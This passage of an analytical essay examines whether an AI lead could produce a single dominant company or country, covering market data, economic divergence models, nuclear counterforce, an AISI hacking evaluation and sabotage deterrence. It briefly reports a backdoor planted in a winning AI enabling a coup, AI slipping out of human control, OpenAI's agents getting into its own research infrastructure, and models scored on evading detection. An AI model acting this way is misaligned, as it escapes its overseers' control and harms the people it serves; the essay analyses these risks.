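The last row overstates Anthropic's lead because the two companies calculate annualised revenue differently. Investors who applied Anthropic's methods to OpenAI had estimated its annualised revenue at about $70 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. On either figure, the market has at least two very large sellers.

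Customers also move quickly between the two companies. Freedom Bunker describes a Journal chart that compares business spending on only these two. OpenAI's share rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% in the weeks after it launched GPT-6 in September, then fell back to the mid-30s. The data come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, so these customers probably find switching easier than most. OpenAI also began cutting prices in June to defend its share, which a company whose customers could not easily leave would not have to do.

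Such large swings are hard to reconcile with strong inertia or a powerful advantage from user data. ChatGPT already had more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and their conversations did not keep OpenAI ahead. *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails?* (Smith, 2026) had pointed out in January that early leaders often lose, as Yahoo did on the Internet and BlackBerry did in smartphones. Current and former OpenAI employees told Smith that the company's high running costs and the similarity of competing products didn't matter because OpenAI would reach AGI first. Smith compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies a bet. The employees' answer assumes that AI is winner-take-all, so it isn't evidence for that claim.

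The case for monopoly based on fixed costs has held up better. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. The Journal puts OpenAI's computing bill at around $750 billion over the rest of the decade. A newcomer would struggle to raise such sums, so fewer companies could remain at the frontier, even while they compete hard. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) already describes much of the AI industry as closer to an oligopoly, a market with few sellers, than to full competition.

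But running costs are higher than in the theory of natural monopoly. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic earned $1.70 for each dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026, so computing took about 59 cents of every dollar of revenue. Part of that presumably paid for training. The larger the share spent on answering customers, the less a company's cost per customer falls as it grows. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* that Anthropic made an adjusted profit that quarter on revenue of $16.8 billion, while OpenAI's losses had been growing. A shake-out like the one among Internet platforms is still possible, but the likely survivor has already changed once, from OpenAI to Anthropic.

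### Outgrowing the world without a war

A company that dominated AI sales would still have to buy electricity, pay taxes and obey courts, but a country with most of the world's economy would be much harder to restrain. Tom Davidson asks in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms.

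Ordinary growth doesn't allow this, because two economies growing at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. Davidson argues that AI able to do all mental and physical work would change the pattern. People can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers, but an economy run by AI could build more chips and robots, which would produce still more. Larger economies might then grow faster than smaller ones. (He notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.)

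In his simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its output, Y, which gives this formula:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the starting output and k sets the pace of growth. Suppose two economies have equally good technology and differ only in starting output, with one producing 60 units and the other 40. They start out growing at 6% and 4% a year. After ten years they produce 150 and 67 units, so the larger one has 69% of the total. Its share rises to 86% after fifteen years and 93% after sixteen.

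Trade makes the condition stricter. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading with other countries while they kept trading with each other, the other three-quarters would grow faster, like one large economy. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar increase would give the United States about 70%. This precedent is weaker than it sounds, because Britain's share rose from roughly 1% to about 9%, and a small share is easier to multiply than a large one. But the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so as a group they already have the share required.

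No country can currently make everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML that the United States would have to learn to build from scratch. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A country that had 60% of world output would still have 60% after the break, and would still grow faster than the rest. If its economy could double in a year or less, it would soon recover what it had lost. It might only need to threaten the break, since the others would accept worse terms of trade to avoid it.

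Davidson finds the objection about copying most convincing. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology developed elsewhere. A country that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to prevent such copying, but its own companies would have an incentive to share their technology. An American AI company could earn a lot by having its AI teach German factory workers to build better robots. If several American companies competed for that business, Germany could keep much of the gain, and the robots would be in Germany, where they could build more robots. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so Davidson expects most manufacturing to stay outside it too, even if America has a large lead in AI.

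Davidson concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the others, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. That effort would make the country poorer in the short run and conflict with the interests of its businesses and the values of many of its citizens. He thinks this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their controls on chip exports to hold back authoritarian states. It could also happen if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to run the economy.

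In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one reader thought this gave too much credit to copying. If AI did all the research, no human employees would know the secrets, so spies would have nobody to recruit. The commenter thought even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a large enough head start in an intelligence explosion and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Having no human researchers would do more to prevent leaks from laboratories than to prevent copying of the German robots, because a buyer can take a robot apart whether or not a human invented it.

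Any group that tries this also faces a problem of trust among its members. In a world of 100 equally rich people, if 51 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the other 25. People who foresee this may prefer never to start. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a group together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

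Even a country with 90% of world output might not keep that share, because once technology reached its limits, the leader would stop growing and the followers could catch up. Davidson argues that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that claimed 90% of the solar system's energy while it was ahead would stay ahead after everyone else had the same technology. He leaves open whether a country with 60% of output could claim more than 60% of those resources.

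Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, and calls it unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, then more physical capital than everyone else combined before the monopoly ended. The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. If the company started with $1 trillion and had nine months, its factories and robots would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson had estimated that they would at first double about once a year, and at that rate the same growth would take nine years. He later decided that AI at the end of a software explosion might speed this up considerably. The government would also have to let the company acquire the industrial base of a great power without intervening.

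### Three gaps between two economies

Davidson's argument depends on larger economies growing faster simply because they are larger. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American research organisation RAND, examines other ways a lead could widen, such as learning from use and reinvesting income. Sytsma uses "decisive economic advantage" for a state of competition in which economic feedback keeps widening the leader's advantage until the follower can't restore the balance. The term covers what the leader would have the resources to do, but not whether it would use force.

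His model has two economies, a leader and a follower. He assumes that AI can do any job a person can and that it reliably does what its operators want. The second assumption is also part of Yudkowsky's claim that one actor can win even if no one makes a mistake, so the model is a fair test of the economic side of that claim.

The model tracks three gaps. The technology gap, x, is how much more productive the leader's technology is. The deployment gap, z, is how much more widely the leader uses AI across its economy. The hardware gap, h, is how much more computing capacity it has. Together they determine the income gap, y. All of these gaps are logarithms of ratios, so when a gap doubles, the ratio squares. For example, if the leader's technology is twice as productive, doubling the technology gap makes it four times as productive, and doubling the gap again makes it 16 times as productive.

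Each gap changes according to its own equation:

dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The first term in each equation is the leader's head start, which lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. Each λ is a self-feedback term, which describes how a gap affects its own growth. If λx is negative, the follower copies the leader's technology and the gap tends to close. If it is positive, the leader's better technology helps it improve faster than the follower can copy, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion.

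The remaining terms describe how the gaps affect one another. β is how strongly the leader's AI improves through what it learns from using AI more widely, ρ is how strongly better AI increases business use, and μ is how strongly a richer economy increases hardware purchases. An economy can't run more AI than its hardware allows, so τ slows deployment when it outpaces the supply of chips.

### When a lead grows by itself

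If there is plenty of hardware, only technology and deployment matter for whether the gaps grow. Once the head start has faded, they grow without limit if either of these conditions holds:

- λx + λz is greater than zero, so the self-feedback terms together push the gaps apart.
- βρ is greater than λxλz, so the loop between use and improvement is stronger than the forces that close the gaps.

The second condition can hold even when both self-feedback terms are negative. Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, so each gap would shrink by about a fifth a year on its own. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01, less than the 0.04 for λxλz, so the gaps close. If the technology and deployment gaps start out equal, each shrinks at 10% a year and halves about every seven years. A leader that starts out twice as good at both is about 1.4 times as good after seven years and 1.2 times after fourteen.

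If β and ρ are both 0.3, βρ is 0.09, and the gaps grow at 10% a year instead. They double about every seven years, so the same leader is four times as good after seven years and 16 times as good after fourteen. When investment responds quickly, the income ratio is the technology ratio multiplied by the deployment ratio, which would start at 4 and pass 100 after about twelve years. The follower copies just as quickly as in the first case, but the leader learns more from using its AI and puts each improvement to use more widely.

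Slow investment only delays this. If it takes years to build the factories and equipment that better technology makes worthwhile, the income ratio in the example starts at about 2.6 instead of 4. The technology and deployment gaps keep growing at the same rate, and the income gap eventually grows with them.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can learn only from the AI it has the chips to run, so extra demand doesn't help it. But it can spend its higher income on more chips, run more AI, learn more and earn more. When λx is negative, this hardware-reinvestment loop makes the gaps grow if βμ is greater than λx(λh + μ).

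If λx and λh are −0.2 and β is 0.3, the tipping point is a μ of 0.08. With μ at 0.05, the left side is 0.015 and the right side is 0.03, so the leader's advantage fades. With μ at 0.1, the left side is 0.03 and the right side is 0.02, so the advantage grows, though the gaps take about 23 years to double. Sytsma matches μ to the share of national income that a country puts into AI infrastructure, with 0.003 close to what the world now spends on cloud computing and 0.1 comparable to a wartime mobilisation. In this example, the leader would have to put about 8% of its income into AI infrastructure to stay ahead permanently.

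### What the simulations can tell

Nobody has measured most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He varied the length of the head start and whether investment responded quickly or slowly, which gave eight scenarios. In each scenario, the gaps eventually closed in 20% to 24% of the runs, while 39% to 62% reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years. Reaching that gap from an equal start would require the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year.

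The remaining runs also count as decisive economic advantages because their gaps keep growing, but these gaps are much smaller, with the leader on average only 30% richer after 20 years. Longer head starts hardly changed how many runs diverged, but they made extreme gaps more common. Some of the head starts are very large. An average draw lasting two years would by itself make the leader's technology about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

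An intelligence explosion occurred in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. The other 82 got there without one, 80 through hardware reinvestment and two through the loop between use and improvement. That loop seldom produces a gap that large because a leader that uses more and more AI eventually runs short of chips. In a summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with an explosion and 14.5 years without one.

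These shares are not forecasts, because most of the divergence came from the range Sytsma chose for λx. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62.5% of runs. In this model a positive λx always makes the gaps diverge, because λz is always negative and βρ can't be less than zero. If he had drawn λx from −0.50 to 0.30 instead, only 37.5% of runs would have diverged for this reason.

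The chance of a hundredfold gap in the model depends heavily on whether λx is positive or negative. Roughly 78% of the approximately 2,500 runs with a positive λx reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the approximately 1,500 runs with a negative one. Someone who gives a positive λx a 10% chance and accepts the rest of the model should therefore put the probability of a hundredfold gap at about 13%. Someone who thinks λx is equally likely to be positive or negative should put it at about 42%.

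A positive λx also requires more than AI that speeds up its own development. If laboratories shared their advances, as in Burtsev's comparison, progress could accelerate everywhere while λx stayed negative.

The top of the range also rests on a questionable calculation. Sytsma started from Eth and Davidson's six-month doubling time for software efficiency and assumed that automated research would make progress four times as fast. He also assumed that half of this mattered for technology in general and that the leader kept a quarter of the speedup to itself. The leader's technology would then improve about 0.5 log points a year faster than the follower's, so its lead would multiply by about 1.65 every year. But setting λx to 0.5 makes that yearly factor grow as the gap widens. Starting from a twofold lead, a steady factor of 1.65 gives a 24-fold lead after five years, while a λx of 0.5 gives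 one of about 4,600. At the top of the range, the lead therefore grows far faster than the underlying estimate implies.

In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes another of his assumptions and lets people keep some jobs they do better than AI. Extra AI then adds less to income as long as human work still matters, which weakens the feedback, but a decisive advantage remains possible. The model leaves out third countries, alliances, and direct trade between the two economies. These omissions matter if most of the world's factories stay outside the leading country, as Davidson expects.

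### Stopping a leader that is already ahead

Sytsma also tested two policies a follower could adopt once the leader's income reached five times its own. The first, full-stack denial, combines tight controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's ability to build more hardware. The second, ecosystem containment, is meant to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards, purchasing rules and restrictions on access to platforms. He applied each policy at three strengths to the runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap, and counted how many no longer reached it by year 20.

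| Policy and strength | Prevented, with an explosion | Prevented, without an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Without an explosion, strong denial usually works even this late, because it weakens several parts of the reinvestment loop at once. Where it fails, it still delays the hundredfold gap by about seven years on average, compared with little more than a year with an explosion. Strong denial prevents about a quarter of the explosion-driven cases if the follower starts while the gap is still small, and about 12% if it starts at a fivefold gap.

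The policies did poorly against explosions partly because Sytsma gave them small effects. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, while λx can be as high as 0.50. If a leader's λx is 0.30, the policy reduces it to 0.24 and the gap keeps growing by itself. A measure that slowed the leader's research more, or gave the follower more help copying it, would prevent more of these cases. The simulations can't show how many such measures exist or what they would cost.

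A follower would also have to know which kind of lead it faced. A fivefold income gap looks much the same whether an explosion or years of heavy investment produced it, and a follower that waits to find out loses the time when action works best. Sytsma suggests watching how quickly the leader deploys AI, how much of its income it spends on hardware and how much its models improve through use. The leader would presumably notice the follower's preparations too, but the model doesn't include any response from the leader.

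## When a lead in AI becomes power over rivals

Outgrowing the rest of the world would take years, even in models that favour the leader. A leader might gain power over rivals faster by turning better AI directly into weapons, defences or control over other governments. But after an AI designs an excellent missile interceptor, somebody still has to build it, test it, make thousands more and put them in place. Meanwhile, rivals keep improving their own AI, and they can see at least some of what the leader is building.

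### Two conditions

The leader in AI can dominate its rivals only if it can turn its lead into power quickly enough. It has to do this in less time than the lead lasts, because after that its rivals have equally good AI. It also has to do it before they can respond by building defences, hiding their weapons or attacking first. A leader that takes longer than its lead lasts may still finish its weapon before anyone else, because the others started later, but they will have had time to design defences with AI as good as the leader had when it began.

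Suppose a country is five months ahead, and its AI is unusually good at finding flaws in software. It needs three weeks to break into the air defences, power grid and military communications of a neighbour that has no nuclear weapons. The neighbour would need two months to discover the intrusion and replace the software. The break-in is finished before the neighbour can do this and before the lead runs out, so the leader can switch off all these systems on the day its army crosses the border.

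Suppose the same country wants to neutralise a nuclear rival by putting a shield of interceptors into orbit. This takes three years. The rival has equally good AI after five months. It sees the rockets going up and needs about a year to build decoys and extra missiles. The plan fails both conditions. A faster plan could still fail the second condition. A weapon that takes four months to build would be ready before the lead ran out, but would achieve little if the rival could send its submarines out of reach within a week.

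### The case for a decisive lead

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a superintelligent AI could be good at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons research all at once, and that an AI good enough at improving itself could acquire whichever of these skills it lacked. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner applied a similar argument to states in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thinks that during a rapid intelligence explosion, AI could go from roughly human-level to far beyond any human in a few months, and that the resulting military advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Amadori and colleagues quote him at length as a source for the dominance doctrine.

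According to the doctrine, AI would meet both conditions. AI that automates AI research would widen the lead, so the lead would last long enough. The same AI would speed up weapons research, and robot factories would speed up production, so the leader could turn its lead into military power sooner. Aschenbrenner imagines factories turning out thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Finally, the leader would act before its rivals could respond, perhaps with drone swarms, hacking that disables their ability to retaliate, or what RAND researchers have called "fog-of-war machines", which make battlefield information untrustworthy. It could then shut down every other AI project by force or the threat of it.

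This works only if all the parts arrive at about the same time. An intelligence explosion that runs on existing chips could be over in months, while the robot factories might take years to build. Until then, the leader would have vastly better AI but much the same military as before.

The winner would also have to remain a single actor. Amadori and colleagues point out that an engineer or a hacker could plant a backdoor in the winning AI, and that whoever controlled it could overthrow the winner's own government in a "snap coup". *Against racing to AGI* adds that faster progress makes it more likely that nobody stays in control of the AI, in which case no country has a decisive advantage. Yudkowsky's claim could still be true despite both objections, since a coup leader or an uncontrolled AI would be a single winner, but that is little reassurance to a government that races to protect itself.

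### Rivals one step behind

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it is wrong to compare future AI with present armies, as proponents of the dominance doctrine often do, because the country in second place will have improved too. They number successive levels of AI capability, with today's at 1. To dominate its rival, the leader might need to be at level 30 while the rival is still at level 15, in which case no single step between levels would be decisive.

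How much this helps the rival depends on how fast AI advances. A four-month lead amounts to four levels if AI advances one level a month, well short of the fifteen in their example, but about seventeen if it advances one level a week. So their objection is strong if progress is steady and much weaker during an intelligence explosion, as they partly concede.

But armies don't improve as fast as software. If a factory takes a year to start production, the AI will have designed better weapons long before the first ones are delivered. *Against racing to AGI* cites the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who judge from the history of general-purpose technologies that AI is unlikely to bring rapid military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and robotics has progressed too slowly to produce them quickly.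 A rival may also be able to defend itself with the same inventions. *Emerging technologies and the future of strategic stability* says that adversaries may restore the balance this way, but that it isn't yet clear how.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and no other country had one until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For just over four years, the American lead was therefore infinite in relative terms, because the Soviet Union had no bombs.

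The American nuclear arsenal was very small in absolute terms. It held two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in the middle of 1946, thirteen in the middle of 1947 and fifty in the middle of 1948. The bombs were stored in pieces, and a team of about forty men needed two days to put one together. Only about thirty bombers could carry them. The stockpile reached roughly 170 in 1949, as the American monopoly was ending.

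In the spring of 1949 a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied the likely effects of the Air Force's plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on seventy Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30-40% of Soviet industry. But it did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, or the bombing to do much to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe and the Middle East.

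The monopoly therefore failed both conditions. After almost four years, the Americans still hadn't built an arsenal that their own planners thought could win the war by itself. The Soviet Union didn't need a bomb to respond, because it already had an army in the middle of Europe. The monopoly didn't even make Stalin especially cautious. He blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, when he had no bomb and Truman had about fifty. The Americans sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb.

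The Americans also didn't know how long they had. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely get the bomb in the middle of 1953. A country planning to turn its lead into power over its rivals by 1952 would have thought it had plenty of time, but the first Soviet test came eight weeks after that estimate.

This case can't show that an attempt at world control would have failed, because the United States never made one. It shrank its armed forces from 12 million people to about 1.5 million within two years, and in 1946 it offered to put atomic energy under international control. A different government might have chosen otherwise and built bombs much faster.

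Later events give the dominance doctrine more support. By 1955 the Americans had about 2,400 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had perhaps 200. The American lead had shrunk from a monopoly to a ratio of about 12 to 1, yet the United States was far better able to destroy its rival. Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the United States briefly had nuclear primacy in the 1950s, which means it could have destroyed Soviet nuclear forces without suffering a devastating reply. So a lead can become more dangerous even as it shrinks in relative terms, if the leader's absolute power grows fast enough.

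If AI made both sides' weapons programmes ten times as fast, the four-year monopoly would shrink to about five months, close to the present gap between the best closed and open-weight models. By that analogy, a lead of today's length would again be too short.

### Could AI find and stop nuclear weapons?

A country with nuclear weapons can punish an attacker even after losing a war, if some of its weapons survive the first attack. Each of the great nuclear powers can do this to the others, which is called mutual assured destruction. To end it, an attacker would need to carry out a counterforce strike, which destroys the enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them.

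Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists six things that such an attacker must do at the same time. It must prevent the enemy from launching while the attacking missiles are in flight, find and sink the missile submarines, find and hit the truck-mounted launchers, and score almost direct hits on the silos. It must also shoot down any missiles that survive, and its leaders must overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that cost, not physics, has kept this out of reach. He thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to design and build by the mid-2030s.

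The obstacles are mixed. For the four main tasks they look roughly like this:

| Task | Physical obstacle | What cheaper or faster design could change |
|---|---|---|
| Find submarines | Seawater absorbs light and radar; ice hides wakes | Number of satellites; underwater drones that can trail a submarine unaided |
| Find mobile launchers | Satellites can't see into tunnels | Number of radar satellites; speed of image analysis |
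| Hit silos before launch | Missiles need minutes to arrive | Accuracy; size of warhead |
| Stop surviving missiles | Most orbiting interceptors are out of reach at any moment | Cost and reliability of each interceptor |

Submarines are the hardest to find. In some conditions a moving submarine leaves a wake on the surface that radar satellites can detect. Satellites that measure depth with pulses of light could find even a stationary one down to about 200 metres, Pimpale writes, but only in clear weather. Better AI can make these satellites cheaper and read their images faster, but it can't make light travel further through seawater. A captain who knows about the satellites could dive deeper, stay under cloud or patrol beneath the Arctic ice. To keep track of a submarine after finding it near the surface, the attacker would need underwater drones that follow it for weeks without human help.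 Today's drones can't operate well enough on their own to do this, but that is a design problem rather than a physical limit.

Mobile launchers are much easier to destroy in a surprise attack. In peacetime, according to Pimpale, Russia and China keep theirs in garrisons, where they are as easy to hit as silos. The attacker then has to locate a handful of submarines and destroy everything else before the enemy can fire. A missile launched on a low path from a nearby submarine could travel 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, while leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the warning and order a reply. In a crisis, however, the attack becomes harder because the launchers move into forests and tunnels and more submarines put to sea.

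The attacker also needs defences that can intercept the weapons it fails to destroy. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, and Pimpale puts the accuracy of each at 55%. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it could engage only eleven warheads, and its chance of stopping them all would be about 63%, assuming each interceptor's success was independent of the others. A single submarine can carry many times more warheads than that. Pimpale proposes to solve this with thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space. The system needs so many in space because satellites in low orbit circle the Earth about every ninety minutes and can't stay above a launch site.

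### Costs and construction time

Pimpale's argument centres on cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side relying on missile defence loses the spending race. If interceptors cost $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, the defender wins easily. But that would require the price of an interceptor to fall a hundredfold. The tenfold fall Pimpale expects would only bring it down to the price of a missile.

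Pimpale's own evidence suggests that even a tenfold saving would be hard to achieve. He uses the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how much of their work is intellectual. Research and administration make up about half to two-thirds of their spending, so if AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale replies, in effect, that the remaining costs also include much engineering work, and that bought-in parts are expensive mainly because of the design and testing behind them. A satellite's star tracker, for instance, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost a few thousand. Automating that work too could increase the savings, but they would still fall far short of a hundredfold.

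The argument also assumes that the rival has no useful AI of its own. If the leader's AI cuts costs tenfold and the follower's cuts them fivefold, the interceptor costs $1 million and the missile $200,000. Missile defence still loses on cost, because an interceptor costs five times as much as a missile, down from ten times.

Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to build all this. China has been about seven months behind the United States on average, so the American lead would have to become several times longer to satisfy the first condition. Faster research would shorten the work only so far. If design takes 70% of a five-year programme and AI reduces that time to nothing, building and testing still take eighteen months. Pimpale accepts that AI stops speeding up research once people can't run experiments fast enough to supply it with results.

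Rivals can be slow too. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States formally began building its newest class of missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish the first in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. A country that needed a new submarine to counter every new sensor would fall far behind, but many other countermeasures are faster. A government can dig tunnels and build decoys fairly quickly, disperse its launchers within days, and adopt a policy of firing as soon as it detects an attack. These measures may be enough to keep the second condition from being met, though a policy of firing on detection makes an accidental war more likely.

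The attacker might try to hide its preparations. Pimpale suggests that it could pass off weapons in orbit as a data centre in space. Secrecy would deny the rival time to respond, but the attacker would gain nothing unless it went through with the strike. A public build-up could lead the rival to give in without a war, but it would also give the rival years of warning.

An attacker would need to be nearly certain of success. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much a country would have to gain before a nuclear first strike was worth the risk:

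V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of the strike. If I is 1 and D is 1,000, the prize has to be worth about 1,000 to justify a strike with a 50% chance of success. At 90% it has to be worth 112, and at 99% only 11. AI that raised an attacker's confidence from 90% to 99% would therefore justify a strike for a prize about a tenth as large.

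The paper argues that a race to AGI has no equivalent of D, because the winner dominates the loser completely and the loser can't strike back. Waiting would then protect nobody, and both sides would have every reason to rush. But whether the loser can strike back is the point in dispute. If it still has nuclear-armed submarines at sea when its rival completes AGI, D is as large as it ever was. A commentary from LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, similarly argues that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world.

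On present evidence, nuclear deterrence would probably survive a lead of a few months in AI. It looks much less secure against a lead of several years, or against AI that could build factories as quickly as it now writes software. Fearon's argument that rivals could protect their deterrents with countermeasures is therefore strongest if those rivals start early.

### A sudden jump in hacking

Besides finding weapons and shooting down missiles, an attacker could try to cut the links between a government and its nuclear forces. Rodriguez lists this among the ways around deterrence in a summary of an interview with the policy researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani. Hacking, one possible way to do this, also needs less construction than any other form of power, so it comes closest to meeting both conditions.

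On 1 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published the results of its hardest hacking test so far. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

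The models had to take over the computers in the company's research division without being told how. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that no model had beaten the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

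Part of the jump from no successes to nothing but successes in one generation comes from how the test counts success, so the jump is weaker evidence than it seems that a single step can be decisive. Suppose a break-in takes twenty steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed about once in a hundred attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed about 82 times. Steady improvement at each step can therefore look like a leap in the final result. This doesn't help the owner of the network much, since a defence that works now may still fail a few months later.

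The test was also easier than a real attack in several ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no human or AI defenders to notice the intruder and respond, and the institute had turned off one important Windows security feature for technical reasons. A misconfigured router gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, so they never had to break through the outer defences. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

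Another evaluation suggests that hiding remains a weakness. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a sharp rise in the model's ability to find and exploit serious flaws, but the model scored only one percentage point higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on evading detection (52% against 51%). It also did not successfully attack any fully hardened targets. An attacker who wanted to disable a nuclear command network would need to stay hidden in that kind of target until the right moment. Pimpale thinks it unlikely that anybody could hack early-warning systems outright, though an attacker might confuse or delay them.

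The advantage may not last long either. Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, which leaves a leader some months to attack in ways others can't. The median run takes under a day, well within that time. But breaking into a network is very different from ruling the country that owns it, and *Against racing to AGI* observes that even states with strong hackers have seldom done severe, targeted damage in wartime.

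### Sabotaging the leader

A rival that can't build defences in time could try to disable the leader's AI project instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states rely on this threat, which it calls mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, no state would try to build superintelligence, because each would expect its rivals to stop it if it came close, first with covert sabotage, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missile strikes on its data centres.

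In terms of the two conditions, the threat of sabotage works by making a rival's response very fast. Suppose a leader is four months ahead and each act of sabotage delays it by six weeks. Three successful attacks would erase the lead, unless the leader also sabotaged its rival.

Hendrycks and his co-authors don't expect such a standoff to stay stable on its own. They compare it to nuclear deterrence, which the superpowers protected in 1972 with a treaty that kept both vulnerable by limiting missile defences. They want AI powers to agree on how serious each kind of sabotage is, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a war. They would also put data centres far from cities and let rivals observe them, much as the Open Skies Treaty allowed unarmed flights over military sites.

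Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves study but doubt that it would be stable. A leading project could use its AI to find and fix flaws in its defences until hackers and saboteurs could no longer do much harm, leaving its rivals with only missiles. Companies' defences are not yet that strong. OpenAI's own agents got into its research infrastructure in July 2026, although they began with more access than a foreign spy would have. Deterrence by missile could go wrong through a simple mistake, for example if a government bombed a hidden data centre because it wrongly believed that a rival was training a forbidden model there.

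They also expect the threat to weaken over time. Bombing a data centre doesn't destroy the algorithms, and better algorithms and chips will eventually let a project do without a giant data centre. Sabotage could then delay the most advanced AI but not prevent it indefinitely. During the delay, states might train their AI systems to seek power over a rival, which could make those systems harder for anyone to control, but researchers would also have more time to work out how to control them.

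Pimpale adds that a rival has to sabotage the leader early, while the gap still looks manageable, because attacking the next training run is too late once the leader has trained a sufficiently capable AI. That early, the rival can't be sure that the leader would ever gain a decisive advantage, and an attack on data centres or researchers would probably start a war. The decision to sabotage therefore depends on what each government believes about the other's chances.

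## Whether expectations and choices create the winner

A government that expects a rival to gain power over it may spy, sabotage or race, whether or not it is right. Hanson argued in "Total Tech Wars" that such expectations can turn any large new technology into a fight for supremacy. A single winner might then emerge mainly because people believed there had to be one.

### A war that one side can start by believing in it

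Hanson thought that every new technology can look like a contest, because some people gain more from it than others. Any contest can look like a total war, in which the other side wants complete victory and each side gains only what the other loses.

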